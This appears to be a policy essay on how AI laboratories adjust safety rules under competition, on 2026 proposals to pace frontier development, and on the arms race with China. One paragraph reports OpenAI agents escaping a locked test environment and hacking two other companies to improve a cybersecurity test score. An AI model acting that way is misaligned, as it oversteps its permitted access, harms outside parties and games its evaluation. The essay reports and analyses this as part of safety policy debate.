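Several laboratories take rivals into account in their safety rules. OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

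In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival's weak ones already posed a serious risk to the world, because doing so would add little to the danger. If it did, it promised to say so publicly and to press the American government for regulation. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them.

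Anthropic's reasoning is better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a second weak model adds little. An AI that escapes its developer's control is a different matter, because every careless laboratory is another chance for it to happen. If two laboratories each run an independent 10 percent risk, the total is

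$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$$

The second laboratory has nearly doubled the danger. A clause that treats both kinds of risk alike is too permissive about loss of control.

The companies revise these documents often, and a clause shows only what a company allows itself to do. Testing times come closer to showing what companies actually do. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People who had worked on the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, which could also be true.

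The competitors in that account were mostly other American companies, such as Meta, Google and xAI, so even if competition did shorten the tests, claims about China may have played no part. The same is true of the resignations of well-informed safety researchers. Several prominent ones left American laboratories in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of work there and at OpenAI. According to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), Coxon wrote that neither of the two San Francisco companies was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

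Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety thresholds for military AI than engineers would accept elsewhere. They also argue that this weakens American security, because an enemy can exploit an unreliable system.

Their best evidence is a comparison with the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should kill at most 100 people per million each year, about the risk people accept in daily life, and that designers should aim for far fewer. The arms race did not prevent Americans from setting strict standards for civilian reactors. American weapons plants, however, operated in secret and badly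 contaminated places such as Hanford in Washington State.

Laboratories have also held back while competing. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause shows that a company can stop when something has visibly gone wrong, but not that OpenAI would have stopped on a warning alone.

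In November 2026, without having had a disaster of its own, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think Anthropic would lose the race by waiting two weeks.

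Governments that talk about a race have also cooperated. The Trump administration set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* recommended placing outside evaluators in laboratories. In May, according to the Future of Life Institute's *White House working group on AI* (2026), the administration was considering a group to oversee testing of powerful models before their release.

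### The pacing dispute of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading American laboratories published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed within a day or so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the aim and said that the world might one day need to pace AI (statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

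Amodei went further in September and argued that companies should already be slowing down. He proposed that laboratories admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits, and that the United States seek agreements with China while keeping its export controls. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

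OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits that week (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). David Sacks, a former AI czar who still advised the White House, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*). The phrase means that a company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. In September, Sacks had called the alarm a political ploy and suggested that somebody had orchestrated Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

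In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), Constantin reported that Sacks had told the two companies to go ahead and slow down without asking the government for anything in return. He wanted product liability lawsuits by people harmed by AI to discipline the companies, rather than a system of official approval.

The charge of regulatory capture deserves some weight. Karpf, who favours regulation, also pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. But a waiting period on the most advanced models restricts the leader more than the companies behind it, so it is a poor way to protect a lead. A law requiring expensive audits would fit the charge better, because small competitors would find them harder to afford.

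| Position | What it would do | What it assumes about China |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Build the means to slow down later | Rivals would slow down if each could check the others |
| Amodei | Require waits and outside checks by law, and keep export controls | The American lead can survive some delay |
| Sacks | Let companies slow down voluntarily, under product liability | Winning means that most of the world uses American technology |
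| Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project | Pause now, then seek a deal with China | The lead is far too short for the time that safety needs |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Agree on international principles | Human control matters whoever is ahead |

Sacks's position is easier to understand given his view that America wins if the world runs on American chips and software. A few weeks' delay at the frontier would hardly affect that. Otherwise his position would seem inconsistent with his statement in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 showed how close the race was, because in a close race a voluntary slowdown would set America back as much as a compulsory one.

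Amodei's position depends on how much of the lead the delay would use up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that six more generations of models might lie between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers could keep working with older models during each wait, so the actual delay would be shorter.

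A delay of 12 months would be about four times as long as the measured lag. Chinese companies would not necessarily gain all of that time, because they partly follow the leader by distilling American models and copying published methods. Let *L* be the lead in months, *d* the American delay and *f* the share of it that passes through to China. The new lead is

$$L' = L - d(1 - f)$$

If the United States has a three-month lead and delays its work by 12 months, it stays ahead only if more than three quarters of that delay also slows China. If the real gap between laboratories is six months, the share needs to be only more than half. Nobody has measured this share, *f*. Export controls might raise it by making Chinese companies more dependent on American methods, but they could lower it by pushing those companies to invent their own.

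Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland takes the danger of a Chinese lead seriously and still reaches nearly the opposite policy from the Regulation Sacrifice. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it takes to make AI safe, and better counts of Chinese researchers or chips would not settle that.

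Britain's proposal avoids the question of who is ahead. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement by Prime Minister Andy Burnham that his office published on 30 November, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. China would be part of the negotiations as a G20 member. Countries can sign principles more easily than they can verify that others are following them, and in the models above a promise changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival can find out whether it is being kept.
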